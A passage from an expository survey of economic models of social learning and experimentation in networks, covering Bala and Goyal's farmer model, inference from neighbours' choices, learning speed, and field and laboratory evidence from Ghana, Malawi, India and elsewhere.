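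Agents who plan ahead can still agree on the worse action. Rothschild's shopkeeper could settle on the wrong price even while experimenting optimally. Camargo (2014), in *Learning in society*, shows that a society can overcome this "Rothschild effect" when people also learn from others' experience. The model has a continuum of agents, an idealised population too large for any one person to matter, and each agent observes others at random. As Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn summarise it, the condition for success is that prior beliefs vary enough for each action to look best initially to a positive share of the population. This is close to Bala and Goyal's requirement for an endless supply of optimists, so diverse opinions can be valuable even among people who plan ahead.

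### Whether extra links reduce welfare

Free-riding reduces exploration in all the network models here, but this does not mean people would be better off with fewer links. Manso and Pourbabaee examine whether they would in a two-period model, where agents choose between a safe and a risky action, see some of the others' results, and choose again.

Suppose the safe action pays nothing. If the risky action is good, it is equally likely to pay 1 or lose 0.5, and if it is bad, it always loses 0.5. Two agents believe the risky action is good with probability 0.6 and care equally about both periods. If the chance that they will see each other's results is below 2/3, both try the risky action in the first period. If the chance is higher, only one does. The pair's total expected gain therefore drops by a quarter at 2/3. It then rises with the chance of seeing each other's results, but returns to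 its previous peak only when they are certain to see them.

In a February 2024 version of the paper, Manso and Pourbabaee emphasised that greater connectivity could lower welfare in this way. In the November 2026 version, they treat the drops as specific to small groups whose members do not randomise. If all agents explore with the same probability, adding links lowers that probability but leaves the expected gain per person unchanged as long as they still randomise. In a very large population, the gain per person rises with connectivity and, for intermediate beliefs, eventually levels off.

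Manso and Pourbabaee's result is compatible with Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's random networks, welfare falls only once each agent is linked to a substantial share of the population. Manso and Pourbabaee's large populations have a fixed average number of links per agent, so each agent sees only a tiny share of the others.

Manso and Pourbabaee also find that agents explore more when the number of people they will observe is less predictable but the same on average. An agent who might observe nobody has more reason to explore.

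Extending such a model over many periods raises another difficulty, because a neighbour's action can then reveal that someone further away has succeeded. Salish's 2015 model, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn describe it, puts a version of Keller and colleagues' game on a network where neighbours see one another's actions. Salish avoids the difficulty by assuming that news of every success travels automatically, one link per period. In this model too, people experiment less when they learn from others.

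Whether more information helps can also depend on whether the news is good or bad. *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) studies consumers deciding whether and when to adopt an innovation, such as a new kind of elective surgery. Adoption is irreversible, and adopters' experiences can produce public news. Each consumer is too small to affect what others learn, so there is free-riding but no encouragement effect.

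In a market with bad news, the only possible news is a breakdown, such as a serious complication, which proves that the innovation is bad. While there is no news, consumers become more confident and may want to wait a little longer. If enough news is possible and consumers are patient and not too optimistic, there is a period when some adopt and others wait. Making it easier to share experiences then lengthens this period, slows adoption, and leaves consumers no better off on average, which Frick and Ishii call a saturation effect. If consumers differ, easier sharing can leave some worse off without benefiting anyone.

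In a market with good news, a breakthrough proves that the innovation is good. Consumers who get the chance to adopt either all do so or all wait, and better communication almost always helps them. Markets with bad news differ because a breakdown can change the mind of someone who was about to adopt, so waiting for one can be worthwhile, whereas a breakthrough would only confirm the decision to adopt.

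### When results are private

All these models let agents see at least their neighbours' successes. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) consider two players who take turns choosing and see each other's choices but not the results. A success is again conclusive. A player who keeps using the risky action may have had a success or may still be testing it.

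Players who plan ahead have a reason to hide failure. If one player keeps testing an action after a failure, the other may suspect a success, become more optimistic and test it too. The first player can then learn from what the other does. Suppose a trial of a good action succeeds 10% of the time and is worth twice its cost on average, and players value each period at 0.9 times the one before. A lone player would stop testing when their belief that the action is good fell to about 0.34. A player who expected one more trial to prompt the other to test too would continue until that belief fell to about 0.28.

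Renault and colleagues proved that players with private results always test at least as much as they would if the results were public. If they interpret unexpected choices sensibly and do not randomise, they test at least the socially optimal amount and at most twice that. Hiding results can therefore turn too little testing into too much. Bala and Goyal's agents cannot mislead one another through their choices, because they learn only from results.

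## What changes when agents draw inferences from neighbours' choices

Bala and Goyal's agents learn only from results, so they miss anything they could infer from their neighbours' choices. Suppose farmers A, B and C live along a road. B sees both other farms, while A and C see only B's. A starts out believing with probability 0.45 that the new crop is good, so A grows the old one. B and C start at 0.55 and plant the new crop. All three are myopic and know the network and one another's priors.

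In the first season, A sees B's harvest fail. In the second, B plants the new crop again. B's failure alone would have lowered B's belief to 0.45, and B would have stopped unless C's harvest had succeeded. A can therefore infer that C's harvest succeeded, even though A cannot see C's farm. The table shows A's beliefs if B's second harvest succeeds.

| What A has seen | A's belief, ignoring choices | A's belief, drawing inferences |
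|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B's first harvest fails | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B plants the new crop again | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| B's second harvest succeeds | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the third season, A plants the new crop if A draws inferences, but stays with the old one if A is a bounded Bayesian. If B had gone back to the old crop in the second season, A could have inferred that C's harvest had failed too, and A's belief would have dropped to 0.27.

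B's choice is weaker evidence if A doesn't know B's prior. Suppose A thinks B's prior is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.75. A farmer with a prior of 0.75 would continue even after two failures. B's decision to continue then has a probability of 0.8 if the crop is good and 0.7 if it is bad, so it raises A's belief only from 0.35 to 0.38. A now thinks there is a 64% chance that C's harvest succeeded.

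### Why the reasoning becomes unmanageable

Even when A knows everyone's priors, B's choices don't always reveal what happened on C's farm. After B's second harvest succeeds, B will plant the new crop in the third season whether C's second harvest succeeded or failed. A has to consider both possibilities and reassess them each time B makes another choice.

If a fourth farmer, D, lived beyond C, B could learn about D's harvests from C's choices, and A would have to work out what B had concluded. On a circle, information about one harvest can reach a farmer from both sides, so the farmer must also judge whether two neighbours are responding to the same evidence.

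*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, by Huang, Strack and Tamuz, shows the scale of the problem. Its agents each receive a new private signal every period and see their neighbours' actions. On a line, 100 signals could have influenced an agent's choice by the tenth period. With two possible values per signal, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The paper avoids listing them with an algorithm that treats the two sides of the line separately, but the algorithm doesn't work on networks with loops, such as a grid.

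People who don't know the network have even more to work out. Ten people have 45 possible links between them, which could form about 35 trillion different networks.

### When people see only choices

Models of inference from choices often leave out visible results. In Gale and Kariv's *Bayesian learning in social networks* (2003), each agent gets one private signal at the start and then chooses repeatedly. Agents see their neighbours' actions but not the payoffs. Gale and Kariv found that in a connected network everyone eventually chooses the same action, though their beliefs may still differ.

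Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute this kind of agreement to the imitation principle, under which an agent can, in the long run, do at least as well as any neighbour by copying that neighbour. Bala and Goyal compare neighbours in much the same way, but their agents have to see that a neighbour's action has a higher payoff, whereas Gale and Kariv's agents can infer this when the neighbour keeps choosing it.

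Agents may not reach agreement when they are indifferent between actions. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which four people stand in a line and choose between actions L and H. The first two have signals for L and the last two have signals for H. Each begins by following their own signal, and anyone who becomes indifferent keeps their current action.

The second person sees the third stay with H and infers that the fourth also has a signal for H, since a signal for L would have persuaded the third to switch. The second now knows of two signals for each option, so they are indifferent and stay with L. The third stays with H for the same reason. The first person can't tell that the second is indifferent, because the second would have stayed with L whatever signals the last two had. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the first person remains 69% confident in L and the fourth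 remains 69% confident in H, so neither ever switches.

### Which networks find the right action

Agents who agree may still all be wrong. In *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (2012, published in *Econometrica* in 2015), Mossel, Sly and Tamuz asked when forward-looking agents settle on the right action. Their agents also have one private signal each and see only their neighbours' choices. One example is parents deciding each night whether to lay a baby on its back or its stomach. They see what other parents do but get no direct feedback about how the position affects the baby's health.

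Mossel and colleagues call a network egalitarian if, for some fixed numbers d and L:

- nobody observes more than d others, and
- whenever agent i observes agent j, a chain of at most L links leads from j back to i.

In any equilibrium, everyone in an infinite connected network that meets both conditions is certain to settle on the right action, and everyone in a large finite one very probably does. The signals can be weak, but their strength must vary continuously, which prevents deadlocks like the one among the four people in a line.

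The idea of the proof is easiest to see on an infinite grid where every agent is in the same position. On any date, however late, some pairs of agents are so far apart that no information can have passed between them. Given the true state, the choices of two such agents are independent. But everyone eventually makes the same choice, so if the date is late enough, the two almost always match. If each is right with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 68% when p is 0.8. To match 99% of the time, each must be either right or wrong about 99.5% of the time, and informative signals rule out their being wrong that often. Like Bala and Goyal's theorem about locally independent agents, the argument needs agents whose evidence comes from separate sources.

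Mossel and colleagues' version of the royal family, where everyone can end up copying the royals' mistake, fails the second condition. Only one royal sees anybody outside the family, and that royal sees just one person, so the chain from the royals back to a distant member of the public can be very long. Once members of the public copy the royals, they stop acting on their own signals, which together could have revealed the truth. The chance that everyone copies the royals' mistake does not shrink as the public grows.

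Agents who see nobody can help prevent such a loss. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2011), Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues studied agents who choose once each, in order, after seeing some of the earlier choices. When signals have limited strength, the probability that later agents choose correctly usually doesn't approach 1, but in some random networks it does. In an example described by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the nth agent sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees all the earlier choices. Agents who see nobody act on their own signals. They become rarer but never run out, so others can learn from their choices.

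Planning ahead can make agents learn less. In Mossel and colleagues' "mad king" example, all links run both ways. The king is linked to a regent, a small court and any number of ordinary people, who see only the king. The regent is also linked to a large bureaucracy.

In one equilibrium, the people choose action 0 for two rounds regardless of their signals. If anyone chose 1, the king would choose 1 forever and reveal nothing more. If they all choose 0, they learn from the king's choices what the court knows and later what the bureaucracy knows. Patient people prefer to wait for this information, so the king never learns their signals. However many people there are, the chance that everyone settles on the wrong action stays above a fixed positive level.

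Myopic people would follow their own signals in the first round, and if there were enough of them, the king would almost certainly learn the truth. But the example depends on the king's threat, which people might not believe. Mossel and colleagues suspect that he would have no reason to carry it out if someone disobeyed.

### Why large networks learn slowly

Even when agents are certain to learn the truth, they may take a long time. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* defines the speed of learning as a rate r, where the chance of a mistake after t periods shrinks roughly like e^(−rt). By this measure, n agents who shared all their signals would learn n times as fast as one agent alone.

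If agents see only their neighbours' choices, the speed of learning in a connected network can't exceed:

M = 2 × ln(the most that one signal can multiply the odds)

When each signal is right 90% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 9, so M is about 4.4. An agent alone learns at a rate of about 0.51. Even a network of 1,000 agents therefore learns no faster than nine agents who share their signals, so at least 99% of the information is wasted. When signals are right 60% of the time, as informative as harvests in the running example, the limit is about 40 agents.

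There is a limit to how fast agents can learn. All agents in a connected network learn at the same rate, since each can copy a neighbour. If that rate were very high, other people's past choices would soon be much stronger evidence than all of an agent's own signals. Agents would then ignore their signals, so their choices would reveal nothing new and learning could not continue at that rate.

The theorem is about the long run, but the paper also calculates what myopic agents on a line do in the first ten periods. In every period, they are less likely to choose correctly than a group of five agents who share their signals, whether the signals are right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. By the tenth period, 100 signals could have influenced each agent on the line, but the agent still does worse than the five do with 50, so most of the information in the 100 signals is lost as it passes between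 neighbours.

In Bala and Goyal's model, a farmer learns as much from a neighbour's harvest as from their own. If a thousand farmers in a complete network all plant the new crop, each learns a thousand times as fast as a farmer alone. On a line, each farmer sees at most three harvests a season, including their own, so making the line longer does not speed up anyone's learning.

### Reasoning only about one's neighbours

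An agent could also draw some inferences without reasoning about the whole network. Li and Tan (2020), in *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, studied agents who know only their neighbours and the links among them, and who treat this group as if it were the entire network. The agents receive private signals and regularly tell their neighbours what they believe. Each agent predicts what a neighbour will report, based on what they have both heard, and treats any difference as new evidence:

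new evidence = neighbour's report − expected report

Li and Tan measure beliefs as the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up.

Suppose three agents on a line begin undecided. The two at the ends each get a signal as strong as one successful harvest, which raises their beliefs to 0.60. The middle agent hears both reports and raises its belief to 0.69. Each end agent expected the middle agent to report 0.60, so it infers from the difference that there was another signal and raises its own belief to 0.69. The middle agent expects this, so it does not count the evidence again.

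This rule always gives correct beliefs if the network is what Li and Tan call a social quilt, where any two agents on the same loop are directly linked. Lines, stars and complete networks are all social quilts. In any other network, some sequences of signals lead at least one agent to the wrong belief.

In a circle of four agents, for example, a signal travels both ways around the circle, and the agent on the opposite side counts it twice. The extra copy travels back, and by the fifth period the agent who first received the signal counts it three times. With a single loop, agents who keep getting new signals still learn the truth, because the loop repeats every signal at the same rate.

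Interlinked loops can cause much worse mistakes. Li and Tan give an example with eight agents at the corners of a cube. Each agent's first signal is misleading, and all later signals are correct. By the tenth period, the agents have received 72 correct signals and 8 misleading ones, but each believes there have been 19 more misleading signals than correct ones. If signals are right 60% of the time, each agent puts the odds against the truth at about 2,200 to 1.

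In some networks, beliefs swing back and forth. Suppose agents 2 and 4 are linked to each other and to both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not linked. Only agent 1 has a signal. Agent 3 hears about it from 2 and 4, counts it as two signals, and expects 2 and 4 to learn from each other. They don't, because both know that the news came from agent 1. Agent 3 concludes that each must have received an opposing signal, and that these cancel the two it had counted. If the original signal was equivalent to one successful harvest, agent 3's belief alternates between 0.69 and 0.50 forever.

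Bala and Goyal's farmers can't make either mistake, because they ignore opinions, and they don't need to know who else their neighbours are watching.

### Bandit problems with hidden results

In all these models, agents get evidence whatever they choose. Narayanan's *Social learning via actions in bandit environments* (2022) instead studied groups of any size in a setting like Renault and colleagues', where agents must try the risky action to get evidence. Agents see one another's choices but not the results. A diner, for example, can see whether people keep going back to a new restaurant, but not whether they enjoyed their meals. A single success again proves that the risky action is good.

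An example with myopic agents shows how useful it can be to observe others' choices. Suppose five agents think there is a 0.6 chance that an action is good, and will use it only while that chance is above 0.5. The action succeeds half the time if it is good and never if it is bad. All five try it once. Those who fail lower their estimate to 0.43 and stop, while those who succeed continue. The others see them continue and rejoin from the third period. The group abandons a good action only if all five fail, which happens 3% of the time. If the agents ignored one another's choices, each would abandon it half the time.

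Narayanan's agents plan ahead. In the equilibria the paper examines, each agent stops at a set time if they have had no success. Anyone who continues past that time reveals that they have succeeded, and everyone else then takes up the action. No agent explores for longer than they would alone if they all start with the same belief. When their beliefs differ, some may explore for longer, because stopping early would discourage a more optimistic agent whose exploration is useful to them.

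Seeing one another's results does not always help agents who plan ahead. Narayanan describes work by Heidhues and co-authors on players who can talk to one another. Under some conditions, these players can explore efficiently if their payoffs are hidden, but not if everyone can see them.

### What Bala and Goyal's shortcut costs

Several of Bala and Goyal's conclusions would still hold if their myopic farmers also drew correct inferences from choices. In a complete network, everyone sees every result, so choices add no information and the risk of abandoning a good crop stays the same. The royal family can also still mislead an infinite society. After five royal failures, every farmer returns to the old crop regardless of the harvests on nearby farms, so no one can infer those harvests from the farmers' choices.

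A very confident farmer would still be unlikely to abandon a good crop, because the odds against the truth are a martingale for anyone who interprets the evidence correctly. Connected farmers would still end up with equal payoffs, since each could learn from a neighbour's results as before.

The proof about locally independent agents relies on agents learning only from results. If agents also draw inferences from their neighbours' choices, they can learn of unfavourable evidence from agents further away.

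Inference could make a society give up the new crop. Suppose A now starts at 0.65, while B and C still start at 0.55. All three plant the new crop. A's first harvest succeeds, but B's and C's fail, so B and C return to the old crop. A's second harvest then fails. If A ignores neighbours' choices, the one success and two failures A has seen leave its belief at 0.55, and it keeps planting. But A can infer from B's choice that C's harvest failed, because B would have continued if it had succeeded. Counting C's failure as well lowers A's belief to 0.45, so A also stops and nobody grows the new crop.

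A's inference is correct, and the evidence so far favours the old crop. But if the new crop is good, the society has lost its last source of evidence about it. The same thing would have happened if A could have seen C's farm.

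## How the model compares with field and laboratory evidence

Bala and Goyal made the first comparison with real farming themselves, by simulating the spread of a new crop. They used the same grid of 400 farmers as in their four-crop simulation, but with only one new crop beside the old one. The farmers believed the new crop's success rate was either 0.45 or 0.55, and the true rate was 0.55. Only about 1% of them initially thought 0.55 was more likely and planted the new crop in the first season.

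In one run, three farmers planted the new crop at first. By season 25, one of them had given up after bad harvests, but groups of growers had formed around the other two. By season 50 the groups were almost touching, and 15% of the farmers grew the crop. The share reached 41% by season 100 and nearly 100% by season 200.

Plotted against time, the share of adopters traces an S, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve, in which:

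growth in the share adopting = b × share adopting × share not adopting

A logistic curve fitted the simulated adoption of a new crop with an R² of 0.987, which Bala and Goyal say is in the same range as the fits that the economist Zvi Griliches obtained in a 1957 study of hybrid corn. Griliches also found that farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. In the simulation, raising the new crop's success rate from 0.55 to 0.57 and lowering the alternative's from 0.45 to 0.43 roughly halved the adoption time.

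The speed-up occurs because each harvest of a good crop carries about twice as much information when its probability of success rises from 0.55 to 0.57. If a good crop succeeds with probability π and a bad one with probability 1 − π, each harvest of a good crop raises the logarithm of the odds that it is good by an average of (2π − 1) × ln(π ÷ (1 − π)). This is 0.020 when π is 0.55 and 0.039 when π is 0.57.

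In the model, higher profit does not by itself change how quickly farmers adopt the new crop. If the price of grain doubled, switching would be worth twice as much, but a myopic farmer would still switch at a belief of one half and reach that belief no sooner. The simulation reproduces Griliches's pattern only because a more profitable crop is also easier to recognise as better. Real farmers may have other reasons to switch sooner when more money is at stake.

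### Why an S-curve is weak evidence

A high R² is easy to get when the data rise from near zero to near one. Even a straight line fitted to a perfect logistic curve between 1% and 99% has an R² of about 0.96.

The simulated crop doesn't spread the way the logistic formula assumes, either. The formula implies exponential growth at the start, when almost everyone is still a potential adopter. On a grid, a group of growers can gain members only at its edge, so if it expands steadily in all directions, its size grows with the square of time. A logistic curve through the 15% and 41% in the mapped run would start at about 4%, but the run started with three farmers out of 400, which is less than 1%.

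An S-curve can also arise without any learning. Suppose all farmers know exactly how well a new seed performs, but it suits some farms better than others, and its price falls steadily. Each farmer buys it once the price drops below what it is worth on that farm. If those values follow a normal distribution, the share of buyers follows a cumulative normal curve, which stays within one percentage point of a suitably chosen logistic curve.

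Clusters of adopters can also arise without learning. Neighbouring farms share soil, weather and pests, so a crop that suits one is likely to suit the next. Bala and Goyal compare their clusters with the geographer Torsten Hägerstrand's work on how innovations spread across space, but we cannot use a map of adopters alone to distinguish the effects of learning from those of shared conditions.

Bala and Goyal describe typical simulations in which the crop took hold, and these also don't show how often a crop fails to spread. A lone farmer whose belief that the crop is better starts just above one half has a 9/11 (82%) chance of abandoning it if its success rate is 0.55. If three such farmers had no influence on anyone else, all three would give up in 55% of runs, and those runs would have no adoption curve to fit.

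### Do farmers respond to their neighbours' results?

A better test is whether farmers change what they do after a particular neighbour's harvest. Conley and Udry (2008), in *Learning About a New Technology*, ran this test in southern Ghana, where farmers had begun to replace maize and cassava with pineapples for export to Europe. The share of farmers growing pineapples in the study villages rose from under 10% in 1990 to over 46% in 1997. Farmers disagreed about how much fertiliser the new crop needed.

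The survey followed 180 households in three villages from 1996 to 1998, with interviews about every six weeks. To find out who learned from whom, the researchers asked each farmer whether he or she had ever gone to each of seven randomly chosen farmers in the same village for advice about the farm. They counted two farmers as "information neighbours" if either said yes. The median farmer had two such neighbours.

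Conley and Udry's model of the farmers makes both of Bala and Goyal's simplifications. In the model, farmers maximise the profit they expect from the current planting, and they learn from their neighbours' inputs and profits without drawing inferences from the neighbours' choices. Conley and Udry defend both assumptions with evidence from the villages. Farmers said they cared overwhelmingly about returns from current plantings. They also knew little about whom others talked to and thought it improper to gossip about a third person's farm, so they had little basis to work out what a neighbour had learned from someone else.

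The main difficulty was separating learning from shared growing conditions. If good rain leads one farmer to use more fertiliser and then earn a high profit, the farmer next door may use more a few months later because of the same rain. The researchers therefore controlled for how much fertiliser people on nearby plots were using. This was possible because some farmers took advice from people whose fields were far away, while many who farmed side by side did not talk.

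They counted a harvest as good news if it earned more than the median profit on nearby plots with similar fertiliser use, and as bad news if it earned less. They then looked at 107 occasions on which one of 47 farmers planted again and could have changed the amount of fertiliser.

Farmers were much more likely to change their fertiliser use after bad news about the amount they had used last time. The median chance of switching between using some fertiliser and using none was 13%. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of bad news about the farmer's previous amount raised that chance by 59 percentage points, while bad news about other amounts lowered it by 8 points. When neighbours had done surprisingly well with more or less fertiliser than the farmer had used, the farmer tended to adjust towards their amount. A one-standard-deviation increase in the researchers' index of such news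 was associated with an increase of about 4 cedis of fertiliser per plant, compared with an average of 2 cedis.

This response came from farmers who had recently started growing pineapples, and there was no evidence that experienced growers responded. This fits Bayes' rule, since a new harvest should change a farmer's beliefs less when the farmer already has more evidence. When the researchers applied the same method to maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow, they found no sign of learning. That makes it less likely that a hidden similarity between linked farmers produced the pineapple result.

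Farmers responded more to the harvests of veterans and of people about as wealthy as themselves. This fits Bala and Goyal's rule less well, because a bounded Bayesian gives the same result equal weight whoever produced it. The farmers may have had good reason to weigh harvests differently. A veteran's harvest may reflect the fertiliser more and the farmer's mistakes less, and a much richer farmer's methods may not work on a poorer farm.

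The study supports Bala and Goyal's account of how people use results, but does not test their conclusions about networks. All the farmers in the sample were already growing pineapples, and too few farmers started during the survey to study that decision. People who take up a new crop early may also be unusually willing to learn from others. If so, the study overstates how much farmers in general learn from others.

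The findings vary by place. Conley and Udry describe an experiment in western Kenya in which Duflo, Kremer and Robinson gave a random subset of farmers information about how profitable fertiliser was and recorded who knew whom. Information from neighbours and farmers' own experience both played a very limited role in decisions about fertiliser.

### Do farmers leave the exploring to others?

Farmers who explore less because they expect to see their neighbours' results must be planning ahead, since myopic farmers don't consider what their neighbours are about to try.

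In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), Foster and Rosenzweig used repeated surveys of a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households to study the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution. Not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to adopting them, but it fell as farmers gained experience. Both a household's own experience and its neighbours' experience raised its profits from the seeds.

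The study also found that farmers did not fully account for what the rest of the village would learn from their planting. As a result, too few tried the seeds early on, but this does not show that they were waiting for one another. Bala and Goyal's agents also ignore both what others will learn from them and what they will learn themselves. Foster and Rosenzweig had to treat the whole village as each farmer's source of information, so their evidence is about learning from a village rather than across a particular network.

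Bandiera and Rasul (2006), in *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, asked farmers how many people they knew who were growing sunflowers, a new crop in the area. Farmers who knew a few growers were more likely to plant sunflowers than those who knew none, but beyond a certain number, farmers who knew more growers were less likely to plant them.

Bala and Goyal's model would predict the rising part of this pattern for a good crop. The falling part suggests that farmers who could watch many others put off trying the crop themselves. Myopic farmers would not delay deliberately, though they could appear to if their neighbours' harvests had been disappointing. The farmers' acquaintances were also not assigned at random, so those who knew many growers and still held back may have had other reasons, such as unsuitable land.

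Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite both of these studies, along with work by Munshi, as evidence that learning from others crowds out farmers' own experiments. They also point to the same trade-off in industry. Fetter and co-authors found that when rules required shale gas companies to disclose the chemicals they used, the companies learned more from one another and innovated less.

Their other example, Hodgson's 2021 study of oil exploration, combines features of the models covered so far. Its companies plan ahead and free-ride on one another's drilling, but they draw no inferences from where others choose to drill. Hodgson drops Bala and Goyal's assumption of myopia but keeps their bounded Bayesian updating. Myopia seems harder to defend than bounded updating for a company that can wait to see the results of a rival's well. It is easier to defend for farmers like those in Ghana, who said they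 mostly thought about the crop in the ground.

### Where to introduce a new technique

In all these studies, people had chosen their own contacts and when to begin. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, ran an experiment that controlled where new information entered a network. They worked with Malawi's Ministry of Agriculture in 200 villages and trained two "seed" farmers in each to plant maize in shallow pits, which hold water around the plants. Hardly anyone in the area had used the technique before. It raised the yields of trained farmers who adopted it by an estimated 44%, but digging the pits was hard work.

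The villages were divided at random into four groups of 50, which differed only in how the two farmers were chosen. In the benchmark group, agricultural officers picked them as they normally would. In the other three, the researchers used a simulation:

- In "complex contagion" villages, the simulation assumed that most people need to know two informed farmers before they adopt. It usually selected two well-connected people with many contacts in common.
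- In "simple contagion" villages, it assumed that one informed contact is enough. It usually selected one well-connected person and one nearer the edge of the network.
- In "geographic" villages, it made the same assumption as for complex contagion, but used the distance between homes in place of data on who talked to whom. It usually selected two people who were close to each other but not well connected.

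The table shows third-year results for the 141 villages with data. Each figure for the last three groups is the benchmark plus that group's estimated effect.

| How the two farmers were chosen | Average number of contacts | Villages where anyone else adopted | Other farmers who adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agricultural officers | 13 and 10 | 54% | 7.5% |
| Complex contagion | 17 and 13 | 85% | 11.1% |
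| Simple contagion | 17 and 7 | 73% | 8.1% |
| Geographic | 9 and 6 | 73% | 8.8% |

In almost half the benchmark villages, nobody but the trained farmers was using a profitable technique after three years. A smooth S-curve for the whole district would not show these failures. All three alternatives got the technique started in significantly more villages. Choosing two central farmers worked best, but the differences among the three could be due to chance, as could the differences in the share of farmers who had adopted by the third year.

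This seems to contradict Sadler's advice to introduce an innovation through people who are disconnected from one another, but the running example suggests that the better approach depends on the villagers' initial beliefs. Suppose they start with a belief of 0.35 and two trained farmers each plant a good crop once. One success would raise a villager's belief only to 0.45, so someone who sees just one of the farmers will not plant the crop next season. Someone who sees both will plant it if both harvests succeed, which has a probability of 0.36. Pessimists need more evidence than one neighbour can quickly provide, so it helps if the trained farmers' contacts overlap. If the villagers start at 0.55, they will try the crop anyway, and the danger is that they all see the same two failures.

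In Malawi, Beaman and colleagues found that 18% of households were linked to both farmers selected under complex contagion, compared with 6% under simple contagion. They also found that people linked to two trained farmers were more likely to learn about pit planting and adopt it than people linked to one, after controlling for their position in the network.

This fits a rule under which people wait until they know two informed farmers, but it also fits Bala and Goyal's model, where two neighbours provide twice as much evidence as one. The two accounts differ on what eventually happens to people with only one informed contact. Under the two-contact rule, they never adopt. In Bala and Goyal's model, they need enough evidence rather than a set number of contacts, so one neighbour who kept using a good technique would eventually persuade them. Three years of data are too few to show whether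 these people would never adopt or would just take longer.

The experiment also suggests that people learned from more than harvests. Only 30% of the trained farmers used the pits in the first year, even though the researchers gave them a gift worth $8 for doing so. Each village had two trained farmers, so at most 60% of villages can have had one who used the pits. Yet by the second year, someone else had adopted them in an estimated 67% of complex contagion villages. The estimate has a standard error of about nine points, so the comparison is only suggestive, but some villagers may have adopted the pits because they heard how to use them, without seeing a trained farmer's results. Such advice has no effect in Bala and Goyal's model.

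### Experiments in which people see only guesses

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the network and know exactly what each person has seen. In many network experiments, however, people see their neighbours' guesses but not whether those guesses are right. These experiments show how people use others' opinions, but they cannot test whether a group stops producing evidence about an option, because participants receive all the evidence at the start.

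Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran two experiments, one with 665 villagers in India in 2011 and one with 350 university students in Mexico City in 2017. The researchers placed participants in networks of seven. Each participant received a private clue about which of two states was true and made a guess. In each later round, participants saw their neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again.

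The researchers wanted to know whether people reasoned as Bayesians or followed the majority of their neighbours, a version of DeGroot learning. They chose networks on which the two rules often lead to different guesses. Some contained a "clan", a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If everyone in a clan follows the majority and they all agree on the wrong answer, they never change it, because the people outside can't outvote them.

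The Indian villagers kept to a clan's mistaken consensus in 94.6% of the cases where Bayesians would have abandoned it, and the Mexican students did so in 30.3%. Some participants should have been able to work out which clue most of the group had received. A Bayesian who knows this has nothing more to learn from anyone's guesses, but villagers in this position still responded to changes in their neighbours' guesses 94.5% of the time, and students 60.0%.

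The model that fitted the data best had 10% Bayesians in India and 50% in Mexico. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the difference between the samples falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two groups differed not only in education but also in country and year of participation.

Bala and Goyal's bounded Bayesians would behave differently from both types. They learn only from results, so in this experiment they would never change their first guess. Most people use their neighbours' choices as evidence, though crudely. But perfect inference is unrealistic. Chandrasekhar and colleagues considered a Bayesian model in which people allow for one another's mistakes, and estimated that the calculation would take 4.5 hours for a group of three and about 377 million years for their groups of seven.

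Following the majority also makes people more stubborn than Bala and Goyal's agents. Suppose A, B and C all observe one another, and C also observes D. A, B and C have returned to the old crop, while D always grows a good new one. If C follows the majority, C keeps the old crop because A and B outnumber D every season. If C is a bounded Bayesian, A's and B's harvests give C no information about the new crop, so D's successes eventually persuade C to switch. The equal-payoff theorem depends on people responding to neighbours' results in this way. If they follow the majority instead, a connected society can stay divided.

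Choi, Goyal, Moisan and To later tested the effect of a royal family in a laboratory experiment, which the Keynes Fund describes. They published it in 2023 as *Learning in Networks: An Experiment on Large Networks with Real-World Features*. As before, participants received a private clue, guessed, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again. The researchers compared three large networks: one with random links, one with groups that had more links inside them than between them, and one with a royal family as well as local links.

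The royal family network was the most likely to sustain a mistaken consensus, and the network of separate groups was the most likely to keep a mixture of opinions. Both results resemble Bala and Goyal's theoretical results, but the causes differ. In their model, a royal family does harm when its bad harvests lead everyone to stop growing a good crop. In the experiment, nobody could stop new evidence from arriving, and the results were consistent with people following the majority.

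A royal family can be more dangerous to people who follow the majority than to people who learn from harvests. Suppose each farmer on the endless road with five royals starts with a clue that is right 60% of the time. Farmers adopt the majority opinion among the people they see, including themselves, and keep their own in a tie. If at least four of the five royals start out wrong, all five are wrong after one round. In the second round, they outvote the three local opinions that a distant farmer sees, so everybody ends up wrong. The chance that at least four royals start out wrong is about 8.7%, compared with the 1% risk that farmers who learn from harvests on the same network abandon a good crop.

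### Experiments in which people see results

In *Bandits in the Lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had participants play a game devised by Keller, Rady and Cripps, in which a single success proves that the risky option is good. Like Bala and Goyal's agents, players could see other people's choices and payoffs, but they saw those of everyone in their group rather than only those of their neighbours.

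The players did free-ride, as the theory predicts. They often switched between the two options, and at times one player tested the risky option alone while the others watched. Myopic players would have had no reason to do either. So myopia is a poor description of people who understand the problem and can see that others will supply the evidence.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, studied groups of 16 people searching a hidden landscape for the place with the highest score. Each person had three neighbours, and saw where those neighbours had searched and what they had scored. The researchers varied the links so that in some networks short chains connected everyone, while in others information had to pass through many people.

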